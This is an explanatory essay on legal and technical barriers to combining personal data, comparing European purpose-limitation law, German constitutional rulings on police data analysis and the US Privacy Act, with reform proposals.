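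They give three reasons why better AI will not remove the dilemma. Opponents are rare, so a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people for ten threats will wrongly flag about 10,000. People also adapt, by leaving their phones at home or using coded language, so past data predict their behavior poorly. Finally, local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors, which corrupts the data the system learns from.

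The main example is China's health code, which gave each person a color during the Covid-19 pandemic and restricted the movement of those with a red one. People who received a red code by mistake often got no clear explanation and had no workable way to appeal. Anger at such controls contributed to protests in many cities in November 2022, and the government abruptly dropped most of its restrictions in December. The easing followed nearly three years of lockdowns and economic strain, so software errors don't fully explain it.

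The argument from rarity is weaker when records can be joined. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That is true of a single test, but a second independent source does change the arithmetic, as the rise from under 1% to 45% shows. Silos therefore help preserve the dilemma, although adaptation and doctored figures would corrupt both sources.

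A government may also accept the errors. With one source, the agency in the example has 111 wrong flags for each right one. If its leaders think that missing an opponent is more than 111 times as bad as punishing an innocent person, they will act on the whole list of a million names. With two sources, the agency has only 1.2 wrong flags for each right one, and a much less ruthless government might act. Milder measures, such as an extra police check or a refused permit, also make mistakes less harmful.

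Errors can even help a government by making everyone afraid. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that people censor themselves when they believe a system sees everything, but they argue that this obedience is fragile because it hides people's real views from the rulers. Their own account of Iran is evidence against this argument, because although cameras failed to stop women from defying the dress code or millions from protesting in January 2026, the government survived by killing protesters, perhaps more than 30,000 of them.

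Much repression also targets people officials have already identified, so the problem of rare events never arises. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned the health codes of bank depositors red to stop them from traveling to a protest. The officials didn't need to predict who was dangerous, because after the bank's troubles they already knew they wanted to stop its depositors. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI is much better at finding a known person than at picking unknown ones out of a population. Joined files also help officials find a known person, as when immigration officers look for the current address of someone they already want to arrest. If an official already has Joyce's name, one file showing where she will be the next morning is enough to find her.

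## Purpose limitation in European law

European law keeps records apart mainly through purpose limitation, which binds both governments and companies and covers nearly every kind of personal record. An agency that lawfully holds someone's data still needs a justification to use it for something new, including combining it with other records.

### The 1983 census judgment

West Germany planned a census for 1983 that required residents to answer questions about their religion, job, housing and journey to work, or pay a fine. The census law let towns use the answers to correct their registers of residents, and let statistical offices send individual records, without names, to ministries and local planners. According to Albers (2024), the law drew a mass protest and more than a thousand constitutional complaints.

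Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, derived a new right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and personal freedom. Under this right, people in principle decide who may learn and use facts about them. The judges reasoned that people who can't tell what others know about them will avoid behavior that might attract attention. For example, someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay at home, even if no official would ever have acted on the record.

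The court then reasoned that a trivial fact can become revealing when computers link it with others, so no personal data is insignificant once it is processed automatically. A law that obliges people to give information must therefore state precisely what the information will be used for. The legislature must also prohibit other uses, including when one agency asks another for help.

The court upheld most of the census law. It accepted that nobody can list every use of statistics in advance, but in return it required strict confidentiality and early removal of identifying details. It would have judged the census questions differently if officials had been able to link the answers to other agencies' files, for example through a uniform personal identifier.

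The court struck down the transfers to towns and ministries. The law forbade officials to use the answers against the people who gave them, but towns pass entries from their registers on to many other authorities, which could not have obeyed the ban because they would not have known that an entry came from the census. The government canceled the 1983 census and held one in 1987 with added safeguards, according to the Hungarian data protection blog Adatvédelem mindenkinek (2023).

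The judgment is also the source of the phrase *informationelle Gewaltenteilung*, or separation of powers over information. The full German text, which the activist site freiheitsfoo (2013) reproduces, applies it narrowly, to statistical work in towns. Many towns had no separate statistics office, and local officials knew enough about residents to recognize them in supposedly anonymous figures. The court therefore held that towns must separate their statistical work from their other tasks, in effect a constitutionally required organizational silo.

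Lawyers have since used the phrase more broadly for the idea that the state should not act as a single holder of all the information its offices have. This idea fits the court's reasoning, but the court never banned sharing between agencies. It required a clear and proportionate law for each new use, so the legislature can open a silo if it justifies doing so.

### The GDPR's compatibility test

The GDPR, which has applied across the European Union since 2018, puts purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b). An organization must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. A new use can pass in three ways:

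- **Consent or law.** The person agrees to the new purpose, or an EU or national law permits it as a necessary and proportionate way to protect a public interest such as security, tax collection or public health.
- **Research, statistics and archives.** The regulation treats these uses as compatible if the organization applies safeguards, such as replacing names with codes where the work allows it.
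- **Compatibility.** The organization weighs the factors in Article 6(4), which are the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the likely consequences for the person, and the safeguards.

In *Digi* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a reuse of personal data that largely satisfies purpose limitation. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a technical fault. The court saw a concrete link between fixing faults and providing the service customers had paid for, but left the final decision to the Hungarian court. Digi broke a different rule, which forbids keeping data longer than necessary, by keeping the copy for almost 18 months, until an ethical hacker got into it.

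Belgium's data protection authority fined a mayor €2,000 for using residents' email addresses to send a campaign message just before the local elections of October 2018. The residents had given their addresses in correspondence about a planning matter. The table applies the five factors to both cases.

| Factor | Digi's test database | The mayor's campaign email |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, since the repair kept the service running | None between a planning file and an election |
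| Context | Customers expect their provider to fix faults | Residents wrote to a public official, not to a candidate |
| Nature of the data | Ordinary contact and identity details | Email addresses |
| Consequences | An extra copy that could leak | An unwanted political message from the head of the local government |
| Safeguards | Poor, as the hacker showed | None evident |

The campaign email used the less revealing data but failed the test by a wide margin, because the test depends more on how data is used than on how secret it is. The test would therefore cover a supermarket that gave Joyce Hadley's purchase history to a political party, if she lived in the EU.

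The organization that wants to reuse personal data decides for itself whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, usually without asking anyone. A regulator reviews that decision only after a complaint or on its own initiative, and people seldom learn that a company has reused their data.

### Police and the separate directive

The GDPR does not cover police and prosecutors when they deal with crime. They follow Directive 2016/680, which each EU country must write into its own law. When police reuse data for another law enforcement purpose, the directive does not apply the GDPR's compatibility test. It requires that a law authorize the new use and that the use be necessary and proportionate. Under these conditions, police can use records from a burglary case in a drug investigation.

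The directive also requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, victims and witnesses, and it permits the use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary. It does not cover national security. How strictly two police files are kept separate therefore depends mostly on national law, which in Germany has to satisfy the Constitutional Court.

### When combining police data is a new intrusion

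Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, software from the American company Palantir that searches many police databases at once. Its police used their version, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. Hamburg passed nearly the same law as Hesse but had not yet used it. According to *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, published by the German civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, such tools can link police files with phone connection records, the contents of seized phones and perhaps social media.

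In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court (2023) ruled on complaints against both laws. It first asked whether the police could reuse each record at all. An authority may use its own data as a lead for further investigation if it is pursuing the same task and protecting the same interests, such as people's lives. For any other purpose, the court asks whether the constitution would let the police collect the data again for that purpose by equally intrusive methods. Using another authority's data always counts as a new purpose, so the police must label records with their origin.

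The court treated automated analysis as a separate intrusion, so it is not enough for every record to pass that test. Purpose limitation dates from a time when officers read and compared files themselves, and their working hours limited what they could find out. Software removes that limit and can connect records into something close to a full profile. It can also raise suspicions about people nobody suspected before.

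The court was describing an economic silo. The cost of police work had protected people without any statute, and the ruling obliges legislatures to replace that protection with legal limits when they let the police buy software that removes the cost. The rules become stricter as the software becomes more powerful:

| What the law lets the software do | What the constitution requires |
|---|---|
| Build detailed profiles, or use unlimited data and methods | An identifiable danger to life, physical safety, liberty or something equally weighty |
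| Make less serious intrusions | An identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a lower threshold if the interest is especially weighty |
| Find only what officers could realistically have found by hand, more slowly | Purpose limitation alone may be enough |

An identifiable danger exists when specific facts point to a foreseeable harm; general experience of crime is not enough. The Hesse and Hamburg laws required no such danger. According to the court's summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), they set almost no limits on the data or methods, which could include self-learning systems and searches for statistical anomalies. A witness or victim in one file could become a suspect in another. The states argued that the technology for unlimited analysis was not yet available, but the court judged the laws by what they permitted.

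The court voided Hamburg's provision and let Hesse's continue until September 30, 2023 at the latest, under conditions. Officers needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow. They also had to explain each search in writing and leave out data from phone surveillance and informants, among other intrusive sources.

The judges did not object to combining police data as such. They accepted that the analysis serves a legitimate aim and can find signs of serious crime that a conventional search would miss.

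### What German legislators have done since

The court explained in its ruling how to write a valid law, and many legislatures have used that guidance. Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026) describes a wave of new federal and state laws, two of which already face constitutional complaints. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced that he would seek a legal basis for the state's own system, VeRA (Euro Security, *Herrmann*, 2023).

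By August 2026 the police in several German states were using automated analysis, and there were bills to extend it to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, according to Rohrbach's *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (2026). In September the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed a new Federal Police Act after a mishap in a July vote (Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026)). taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reported that the act covers the use of AI and real-time matching of biometric data such as faces.

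Critics say lawmakers have ignored much of the court's advice. The court explained that a legislature can reduce the intrusion by limiting which databases the software may search. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislatures so rarely do this. An expert statement to Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, criticizes lawmakers who leave the court to develop security law and then copy its limits into their statutes.

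Hesse revised its law, and a complaint from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte challenges the new version too. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, argues that the revised text does not specify which data the system may process, which methods it may use or what kinds of results it may produce. The club also argues that today's language models cannot meet the legal requirements, because they make too many errors and their results are hard to reproduce and trace.

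Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that combining police databases is an intrusion in itself, even before an officer runs a search. The laws let the police copy their databases into one permanent pool that includes victims, witnesses and bystanders. Botta considers the laws unconstitutional because they set neither a threshold for including a person nor a time limit for storing the data. The court's 2023 ruling concentrated on the conditions for analysis, so it has not fully answered this point. This matters because, once the pool exists, only rules on searching it keep the files separate.

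Public opposition has been weaker than in 1983. *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes states passing such police laws one after another with little resistance, apart from a campaign by young lawyers in Thuringia. Pfeffer (2026) notes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools will usually count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties such as human oversight but does not determine which files the police may combine.

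### Rules on combining data inside companies

A large company that runs a search engine, a video site and a map service can build a profile of a user without buying data. The Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect in March 2024, limits this for "gatekeepers", the few companies whose platforms other businesses depend on, such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its core services with data from its other services, or from outside companies, unless the user is offered that specific choice and agrees. If the user refuses, the company may not ask again for the same purpose within a year.

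The act thus creates silos inside a single company, which ordinary property rights and contracts do not do. Germany's competition authority had tried the same approach in 2019, when it prohibited Facebook from combining users' data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites without consent.

The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing people advertising based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political opinions, even if they consent. It also bans all advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in Europe target people by their membership in LinkedIn groups, after civil society organizations complained that the groups could reveal sensitive traits.

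Inference makes the boundary between sensitive and ordinary data hard to enforce. An advertising system can learn to find people who respond to an ad for antidepressants without recording that they are depressed. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about publishing the names of officials' partners, the Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal a trait such as sexual orientation. On that reading, many ordinary records are sensitive, but a regulator would still have to show that the system relied on the trait.

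### The political advertising regulation

Rules on political advertising are stricter. Regulation 2024/900, most of which took effect on October 10, 2025, allows an online campaign to use personal data to select or reach people only if the data came from those people, they gave explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising, and the campaign does not profile them with sensitive data. The campaign also may not target people who are more than a year below voting age.

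Under the first condition, a campaign may not use a purchased file, a voter's record from another agency or a model's guess about her views, even if it keeps the data secure. Newsletters that parties send to their members and subscribers are exempt, as long as the parties do not use the data to choose who receives which message.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, and Meta announced the same in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Their withdrawal went further than the regulation, since campaigns also lost untargeted ads on those platforms. Tailoring ads has only a weak effect on opinions, so campaigns probably lost more by no longer being able to select people and reach them cheaply. Parties can still publish ordinary posts, and the platforms still use their own profiles of users to help decide who sees them.

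The European Commission had itself broken the existing rules. In 2023 it ran ads on X in the Netherlands for one of its bills and used political and religious interests to choose who would see them. The EU's data protection supervisor reprimanded the Commission for this in December 2024.

### Enforcement and consent

Meta's advertising business shows how long a company can keep a combined profile in use while regulators object to each justification in turn.

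- **May 2018.** The privacy group noyb complained, on the first day of the GDPR, that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept personalized advertising as part of their contract.
- **January 2023.** Ireland's regulator fined Meta €390 million. It had been willing to accept the contract argument until the other European regulators overruled it.
- **April 2023.** Meta switched to a different justification, its "legitimate interest" in advertising.
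- **July 2023.** The Court of Justice rejected that argument as well, but suggested that users who refuse could get an equivalent service "if necessary for an appropriate fee".
- **November 2023.** Meta told users to accept personalized ads or pay a monthly subscription.
- **April 2025.** The Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act because users had no free option that used less of their data.
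- **December 2025.** The Commission announced that Meta would offer such an option from January 2026.

The second fine was about half a day of Meta's 2024 revenue. Over these seven and a half years, Meta changed its legal argument several times, and users of the free version had little choice about personalized ads until near the end. Regulators eventually won changes that few users could have obtained alone, and the fines may deter smaller companies more than they deter Meta.

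Consent is the weakest part of the law's barrier between uses of data, because a company with a popular service can ask all its users and design the question. Most people faced with a fee or a long menu will click to accept. In response, the political advertising regulation requires separate consent to use personal data for targeting political ads, and the Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting ads with profiles based on sensitive data, even if users consent.

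Regulators have also fined intermediaries between apps and advertisers. According to a headline in netzpolitik.org's collection *Digitaler Omnibus*, a Microsoft subsidiary must pay a record penalty over sensitive data from Grindr, a dating app for gay men. Such fines come after the data have spread, and regulators can seldom make every buyer delete its copy.

### New purposes by law

Unlike a company, a government can change the law to allow new uses of data. Eurodac, a European database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, began in 2003 as a tool for deciding which country should handle an asylum claim. Since 2015, police have been able to search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crime, including fingerprints collected before the change solely for the asylum process.

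Courts can stop some of these laws. The Netherlands passed legislation for SyRI, a system that combined up to 17 categories of government data, such as tax, benefits and housing records, to flag people who might commit fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck the legislation down under the European Convention on Human Rights because it was not transparent enough for anyone to check. Like the German court, the Dutch court accepted the system's aim but objected to its safeguards, so the legislature could try again.

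To use personal data for a new purpose, a European government usually has to pass a law, defend it in public and show a court that it is proportionate. This is more demanding than the American "routine use", a disclosure that an agency can authorize by announcing it in advance. These requirements protect people as long as the courts are independent and the parliamentary majority is not determined to remove the limits.

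Officials can also ignore a clear purpose rule. During the Covid-19 pandemic, German restaurants used an app called Luca to record their guests for contact tracing, and federal law prohibited any other use. After a man died from a fall outside a pub in Mainz in November 2021, the police wanted witnesses. The local health office simulated an infection so that the app would release the data, and the police contacted 21 guests. Prosecutors later admitted that this had no legal basis. Luca split the decryption keys between the restaurant and the health office, so its technical silo failed when both cooperated. Austria and Estonia build separation into their government systems, which makes some such requests harder to carry out or easier to detect.

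### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the GDPR, the rules on cookies and other digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that its backers promise savings of €5 billion by 2029. Several of the Commission's amendments would weaken purpose limitation:

- **Personal data.** Data would not count as personal for a holder that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if someone else can.
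- **Research.** Reuse for research would count as compatible without the Article 6(4) test, and the definition of research would include work with a commercial aim.
- **AI.** Companies could rely on their legitimate interests to train and run AI systems with personal data, subject to safeguards and a right to object.

The change to the definition would have the widest effect, because purpose limitation applies only to personal data. A company that has a record of where Joyce's phone has been, but no name, could argue that European law places no limits on that record. Its customers could then add the name, which language models are making easier to do.

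The member states' governments rejected this change. The Council of the EU announced their common position in *Digital rulebook*, an official statement of October 21, 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on pseudonymization, the replacement of names with codes. Europe's data protection authorities had warned against the Commission's wording. The Council did accept easier use of personal data for AI training, including some sensitive data with safeguards, and it would let websites measure their audiences without consent.

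The omnibus is not yet law. The European Parliament had not agreed its position when the Council announced its own, and the two cannot begin final negotiations with the Commission until Parliament does. The 2018 version of the GDPR applies until all three reach a deal and the new text takes effect.

Critics disagree about the direction of the Council's text. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes a position that makes data easier to use in most cases, often at the expense of privacy. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council has retreated from simplification. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, thinks a few of the Commission's provisions would simplify the law but more would defeat its stated aims. A study by the European Trade Union Institute,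 which netzpolitik.org reported in November 2026, concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have defended their rights as workers by requesting their own data.

### The British act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and has since amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. Most of the Act's data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. The Act keeps the five compatibility factors but adds a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible. They include preventing crime, collecting taxes, protecting vulnerable people and answering a request from a body that states it needs the data for a public task.

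The British list shifts the decision from the data holder to the government. Under the EU rule, an organization passing on data for a new purpose has to weigh the consequences for the person or point to a law that permits the disclosure. The British rule lets it rely on an entry in the list instead, though the disclosure must still be necessary. Ministers can add entries by regulation, which takes much less parliamentary time than an act. Data collected with consent have more protection, because the holder can use the list only if it cannot reasonably be expected to ask for consent again.

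In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its finding that British law protects personal data adequately, so companies can continue to send data from the EU to Britain without extra safeguards. Once transferred, a record comes under the looser British test.

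## American rules that keep federal files apart

The United States has no general purpose-limitation law like the GDPR. Its nearest equivalent, the Privacy Act of 1974, binds only federal agencies and lets each agency make the initial decision about which new uses of its records are compatible with the old ones. The act covers only one of Joyce Hadley's five files, the tax agency's, which a stricter law also protects.

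### A law written after Watergate

The ideas in the Privacy Act came from the 1973 HEW report, but two scandals prompted Congress to pass it. In Watergate, President Nixon's White House covered up a break-in at the opposing party's offices. In COINTELPRO, the FBI secretly watched and disrupted political groups, including civil rights organizations. Senator Sam Ervin, who had chaired the Senate's Watergate hearings, sponsored the act. Brookings quotes him as wanting "limits upon what the Government can know about each of its citizens". According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the drafters feared that a single institution could one day assemble a detailed dossier on anyone. President Ford signed the act on December 31, 1974.

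The Senate committee dropped private data banks from Ervin's original bill, saying it lacked the time and staff to hold full hearings on them and draft workable rules. Instead, the act created a Privacy Protection Study Commission, which reported in 1977. As of early 2026, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law for businesses.

The act's main rule forbids an agency to disclose a record about someone to any person or other agency without that individual's written consent. Congresswoman Trahan's office counts thirteen exceptions. Agencies must let people see and correct their records. They may keep only information that is relevant and necessary for a purpose set by a statute or a presidential order. They may not record how people exercise freedoms such as speech and assembly, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record falls within an authorized law enforcement activity.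 A benefits agency therefore may not record that a recipient went to a demonstration, though the FBI sometimes may.

An agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, for each "system of records" it keeps. The notice lists the kinds of people and records in the system, the sources of the records and every routine use. Researchers and reporters use these notices to work out what the government holds, but few ordinary people could find the right one. A notice can also make a new intrusion look legitimate. Hu's *The Ironic Privacy Act* describes a September 2017 notice in which the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would add social media data on citizens and noncitizens to its files, although Congress had not explicitly authorized the collection.

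### One request for eight million records

Suppose agency A pays a disability benefit to eight million people. Agency B, in another department, asks for the whole file, with names, Social Security numbers, addresses, bank accounts and diagnoses. B could try five ways to get it.

Agency A would need signed consent from each of the eight million people. It could put a consent clause on the application form, but people who need the benefit will sign whatever the form contains. The 1977 commission thought consent means little when people have no real choice, and preferred to limit what agencies may disclose.

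The need-to-know exception lets employees of the agency that keeps a record see it if they need it for their duties. Courts ask whether an official had to examine the record to do an assigned job properly. B's staff can't use this exception because they work for another department. But the act treats a whole department as one agency. In EPIC's example, the U.S. Marshals Service can pass records to the FBI because both belong to the Justice Department. A could also take B's people onto its own staff, which has led to lawsuits since 2025. The act doesn't require agencies to log internal disclosures, so outsiders may never learn of them.

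Under the "routine use" exception, a federal agency can share records with another agency, for example to detect fraud, after publishing a notice of the disclosure and waiting 30 days for comments. The agency sharing the records must judge the new use compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, but no regulator has to agree.

Courts disagree about what "compatible" means. In 1989 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that Navy investigators could not use this exception to send a Marine reservist's file to his civilian employer, the immigration service. The court required a concrete relationship between the purpose of collecting the information and the purpose of disclosing it. The appeals court in Washington later accepted any disclosure that would not actually frustrate the purpose for which the information was collected, a test that B's request would probably pass.

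Trahan's office gives an example of how far agencies stretch the exception. The Department of Transportation has a system for consumers to report safety violations by motor carriers, such as trucking companies. The system's notice lists disclosure to foreign governments for counterterrorism as a routine use.

Brookings explains how the government could build a central database while following the Privacy Act's procedures. One agency would announce a new system for preventing waste, fraud and abuse, and the others would publish routine uses that let them send it their records. It is debatable whether preventing fraud is compatible with the purpose for which each agency collected its records, but a court might well accept that it is.

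**A law enforcement request.** If B enforces the law, its head can send A a written request that names the law enforcement activity and specifies the part of the record B wants. A may then hand over that part, but it doesn't have to. A demand for eight million complete files would be hard to reconcile with this wording, which suits a request about particular suspects. A must log the disclosure, but it doesn't have to show the entry to the person the record is about, even if she asks.

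**A matching agreement.** The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 applies if B wants to compare A's file with its own to check eligibility for benefits or recover overpayments. Agencies had been comparing whole files since at least 1977, when HEW checked welfare rolls against the federal payroll, and had justified such disclosures as routine uses. A still needs an exception such as routine use to release the records, but the 1988 law adds further steps:

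1. A and B sign an agreement that states the purpose, the legal authority, the records they will compare and the savings they expect.
2. A data integrity board, made up of senior officials, reviews the agreement at each agency. An approved agreement lasts up to 18 months, and the boards can extend it by a year.
3. The agencies notify Congress and publish a notice before the matching starts.
4. B compares the files.
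5. Before B cuts or stops a benefit, it must normally verify the result independently, notify the person and allow time to contest it, usually 30 days.

The last step matters because record linkage produces errors. If B's system links one person in a thousand to the wrong record, comparing eight million people will create 8,000 wrong links, which B has to check before anyone loses money.

Whether the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 applies depends on what an agency plans to do with the results of comparing files. The law mainly covers comparisons that concern benefits, debts to benefit programs and federal staff. It requires an agency to warn people before stopping their disability payments because of a match. The law doesn't apply when an agency compares the same files to find people to deport, so a wrong match can send an officer to the wrong home without that warning.

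Once B has the records, they fall under B's own notice and routine uses. B can then pass them to agency C for a purpose A never considered, unless a matching agreement or a stricter law limits further disclosure.

### Stricter laws for tax, census and health records

Congress has protected some datasets better, including tax returns. Before 1976 a president could open them to other agencies by order. In January 1973 Nixon ordered the IRS to let the Department of Agriculture inspect farmers' returns for statistical purposes, and he withdrew the order only in March 1974, after objections in Congress. In 1972 his counsel, John Dean, had given the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters and staff of Nixon's election opponent to investigate. Walters locked the list in his safe, but a more compliant commissioner could have opened the audits.

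In 1976 Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code so that tax returns are confidential unless the code permits a disclosure. An agency cannot override this rule by creating a "routine use" under the Privacy Act. Another agency can get only the items that Congress has listed for its program, such as investment income for checking eligibility for food aid.

An investigator of a non-tax crime who wants to see someone's tax return must persuade a federal judge that there is reasonable cause to believe a specific crime has been committed. The judge must also find that the information may be relevant and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The rule is looser for a taxpayer's address, which the head of an agency can request in writing for a criminal investigation of a named person. Immigration authorities invoked this provision in 2025. A separate 1998 law bars the president, the vice president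 and their staffs from asking for an audit of a particular taxpayer.

Title 13 of the U.S. Code, which governs the census, is stricter still. Only sworn staff may see individual answers, they may use them only for statistical work, and even a court can't obtain them. The Privacy Act lets other agencies send records to the Census Bureau without consent for census work, but the Bureau can't release personal data. The Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force's *Response to the RFI on Modernizing the Privacy Act of 1974* asks Congress to clarify that Title 13's confidentiality rules take precedence.

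A later Congress can suspend even these rules. It did so during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names of people of Japanese ancestry living in Washington. Historians documented this disclosure only in 2007. About four decades earlier, Herman Miller had assured critics of the National Data Center that census records had never caused a scandal.

Health records have weaker protection. The health department's privacy rule under HIPAA, a 1996 law, binds hospitals, doctors and insurers, including Joyce's. It lets them share records without consent for treatment and payment, and in many cases when a court, the police or another law requires it. They can also give police limited details, such as an address and date of birth, to help locate a suspect. The rule generally doesn't bind an agency that receives a record unless that agency is an insurer or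 health provider.

| Law | Who can allow a new kind of disclosure | What a criminal investigator needs | Maximum prison term for an illegal disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | The agency that holds the records, by notice | A written request from the head of the investigator's agency | None (a fine of up to $5,000) |
| HIPAA privacy rule | The health department, by regulation | Usually a warrant, subpoena or similar demand | 1 year, or up to 10 if done for gain or malice |
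| Section 6103 (tax) | Congress | A judge's order for what the taxpayer reported | 5 years |
| Title 13 (census) | Congress | No route exists | 5 years |

The rules differ most in who can make an exception. An agency head can change the rule on sharing ordinary records in about a month, but needs both houses of Congress to approve sharing tax returns for a new purpose. The prison terms deter officials less than they appear to, because the federal prosecutors who would bring charges work for the same president as those officials.

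### Gaps in the Privacy Act

The act's disclosure ban applies only to a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by name or another identifier. Courts have held that records don't qualify if an agency could search them by name but doesn't. An agency can therefore avoid the act by searching for traits instead. The 1977 commission found that the Veterans Administration had produced lists of names for another agency by searching for psychiatric diagnosis, age and other attributes.

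Selection works this way, because the searcher starts with a description and ends with names. Trahan's office notes that the definition also does not cover questions in ordinary language, which is how people usually query AI systems based on language models.

The Privacy Act covers only U.S. citizens and permanent residents. A 2015 law gave citizens of some foreign countries limited rights to sue, but an asylum seeker or a student on a visa generally has no protection under the act, even when an agency holds the same facts about them as about a citizen.

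An agency that mainly enforces criminal law can also issue a regulation exempting its files from much of the act, including the duties to show people their records and to keep only relevant information. In 2003 the Justice Department used this power to exempt the National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country search, from the act's accuracy requirement. Agencies can't exempt themselves from the ban on disclosure, but they can still share records under the exception for routine uses. The 1977 commission concluded that the act posed no effective barrier to the flow of information among investigators.

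People whose records an agency shares illegally seldom win compensation. They must show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully, and some trial courts have required them to identify the official responsible. The act promises successful plaintiffs at least $1,000, but in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) the Supreme Court ruled that they must prove some actual damages. The Labor Department had put coal miners' Social Security numbers on notices that it sent to other people, and the miner who sued could show only distress.

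*FAA v. Cooper* (2012), a case about two agencies matching their records, narrowed the remedy further. The Department of Transportation sent the Social Security Administration identifying details of about 45,000 pilots and learned which of them had received benefits. Stanmore Cooper had claimed disability benefits because of HIV but had hidden the illness from the aviation authorities. He pleaded guilty to making a false statement, then sued over the data sharing.

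The trial judge found that the government had violated the act. But the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that "actual damages" means proven financial loss, so Cooper could recover nothing for the distress of having his illness revealed. The majority reasoned that the government owes damages only where Congress has clearly agreed to them, and noted that Congress had never adopted the 1977 commission's advice to compensate people for other harms. The dissenters argued that distress is the main injury in most privacy cases.

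*Chao* and *Cooper* remove most of the financial risk of merging files. If A illegally sent B all eight million records and each recipient could claim the $1,000 minimum, the government would owe $8 billion. Under these rulings, it would owe nothing to anyone who couldn't prove a financial loss. Illegally disclosing a tax return costs more, because a taxpayer can claim $1,000 for each disclosure without proving a loss.

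Many people may be unable to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about credit reports, the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs in federal court need a concrete injury resembling one that American courts have traditionally recognized, and that a violation of a statute is not enough by itself. Since 2025, judges have disagreed about whether exposing a person's records to unauthorized officials counts as such an injury.

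The act also gives courts no express power to order an agency to stop sharing records, though they can order the agency to correct a record or show it to the person it describes. People who want to stop a transfer therefore sue under a general law on agency decisions, with mixed results.

### The complaint that the act blocks harmless sharing

The act puts the same requirements on a personnel database and an investigative file. According to Trahan's office, updating a system notice often takes months or years. The delay holds back officials who want, for example, to reuse another agency's information so that applicants don't have to fill in the same form twice. It also encourages agencies to buy data from brokers instead of asking another agency, even though the act tells them to collect information directly from the person where practicable.

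This much paperwork also takes up the time of the people who should be looking for abuses. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that only a quarter of the agencies it surveyed always began privacy assessments early enough to influence a system's design. Most senior privacy officials at the 24 largest agencies had other primary duties.

EPIC accepts that the act causes friction but considers this necessary to protect the information. The two positions are compatible if the act slows down the right requests. A request for eight million diagnoses deserves months of scrutiny, but an office shouldn't need that long to pass on a new address when the person has asked it to. At present, a determined agency can get the diagnoses with a broad notice, while a cautious agency may give up on obtaining the address.

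### Proposals for reform

Several proposals in 2026 called for a stronger Privacy Act. In *Guardrails for Democracy*, Judith Starr (2026) calls on Congress to strengthen privacy rights and independent oversight. In *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act*, Hannah Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues that the act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight because access to data no longer has practical limits.

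The most detailed plan is the blueprint that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in February 2026 for the Congress that convenes in January 2027. It would regulate the purposes for which agencies use personal data instead of the systems that store it. Congress would rate each purpose by its harm and risk, and agencies could process personal data only for purposes that a statute authorizes or that appear on a short list of exceptions. Presidents could no longer create purposes by order. Low-risk sharing would not need consent, and high-risk sharing would need stronger consent than today. The act would protect everyone whose data the government handles, including foreigners.

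The plan would abolish the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions. Congress would write the useful routine uses, such as sharing data to respond to a breach, into law. Officials would apply for access by purpose instead of by database, and their access would end when the statute authorizing that purpose expired. Software would log what they did.

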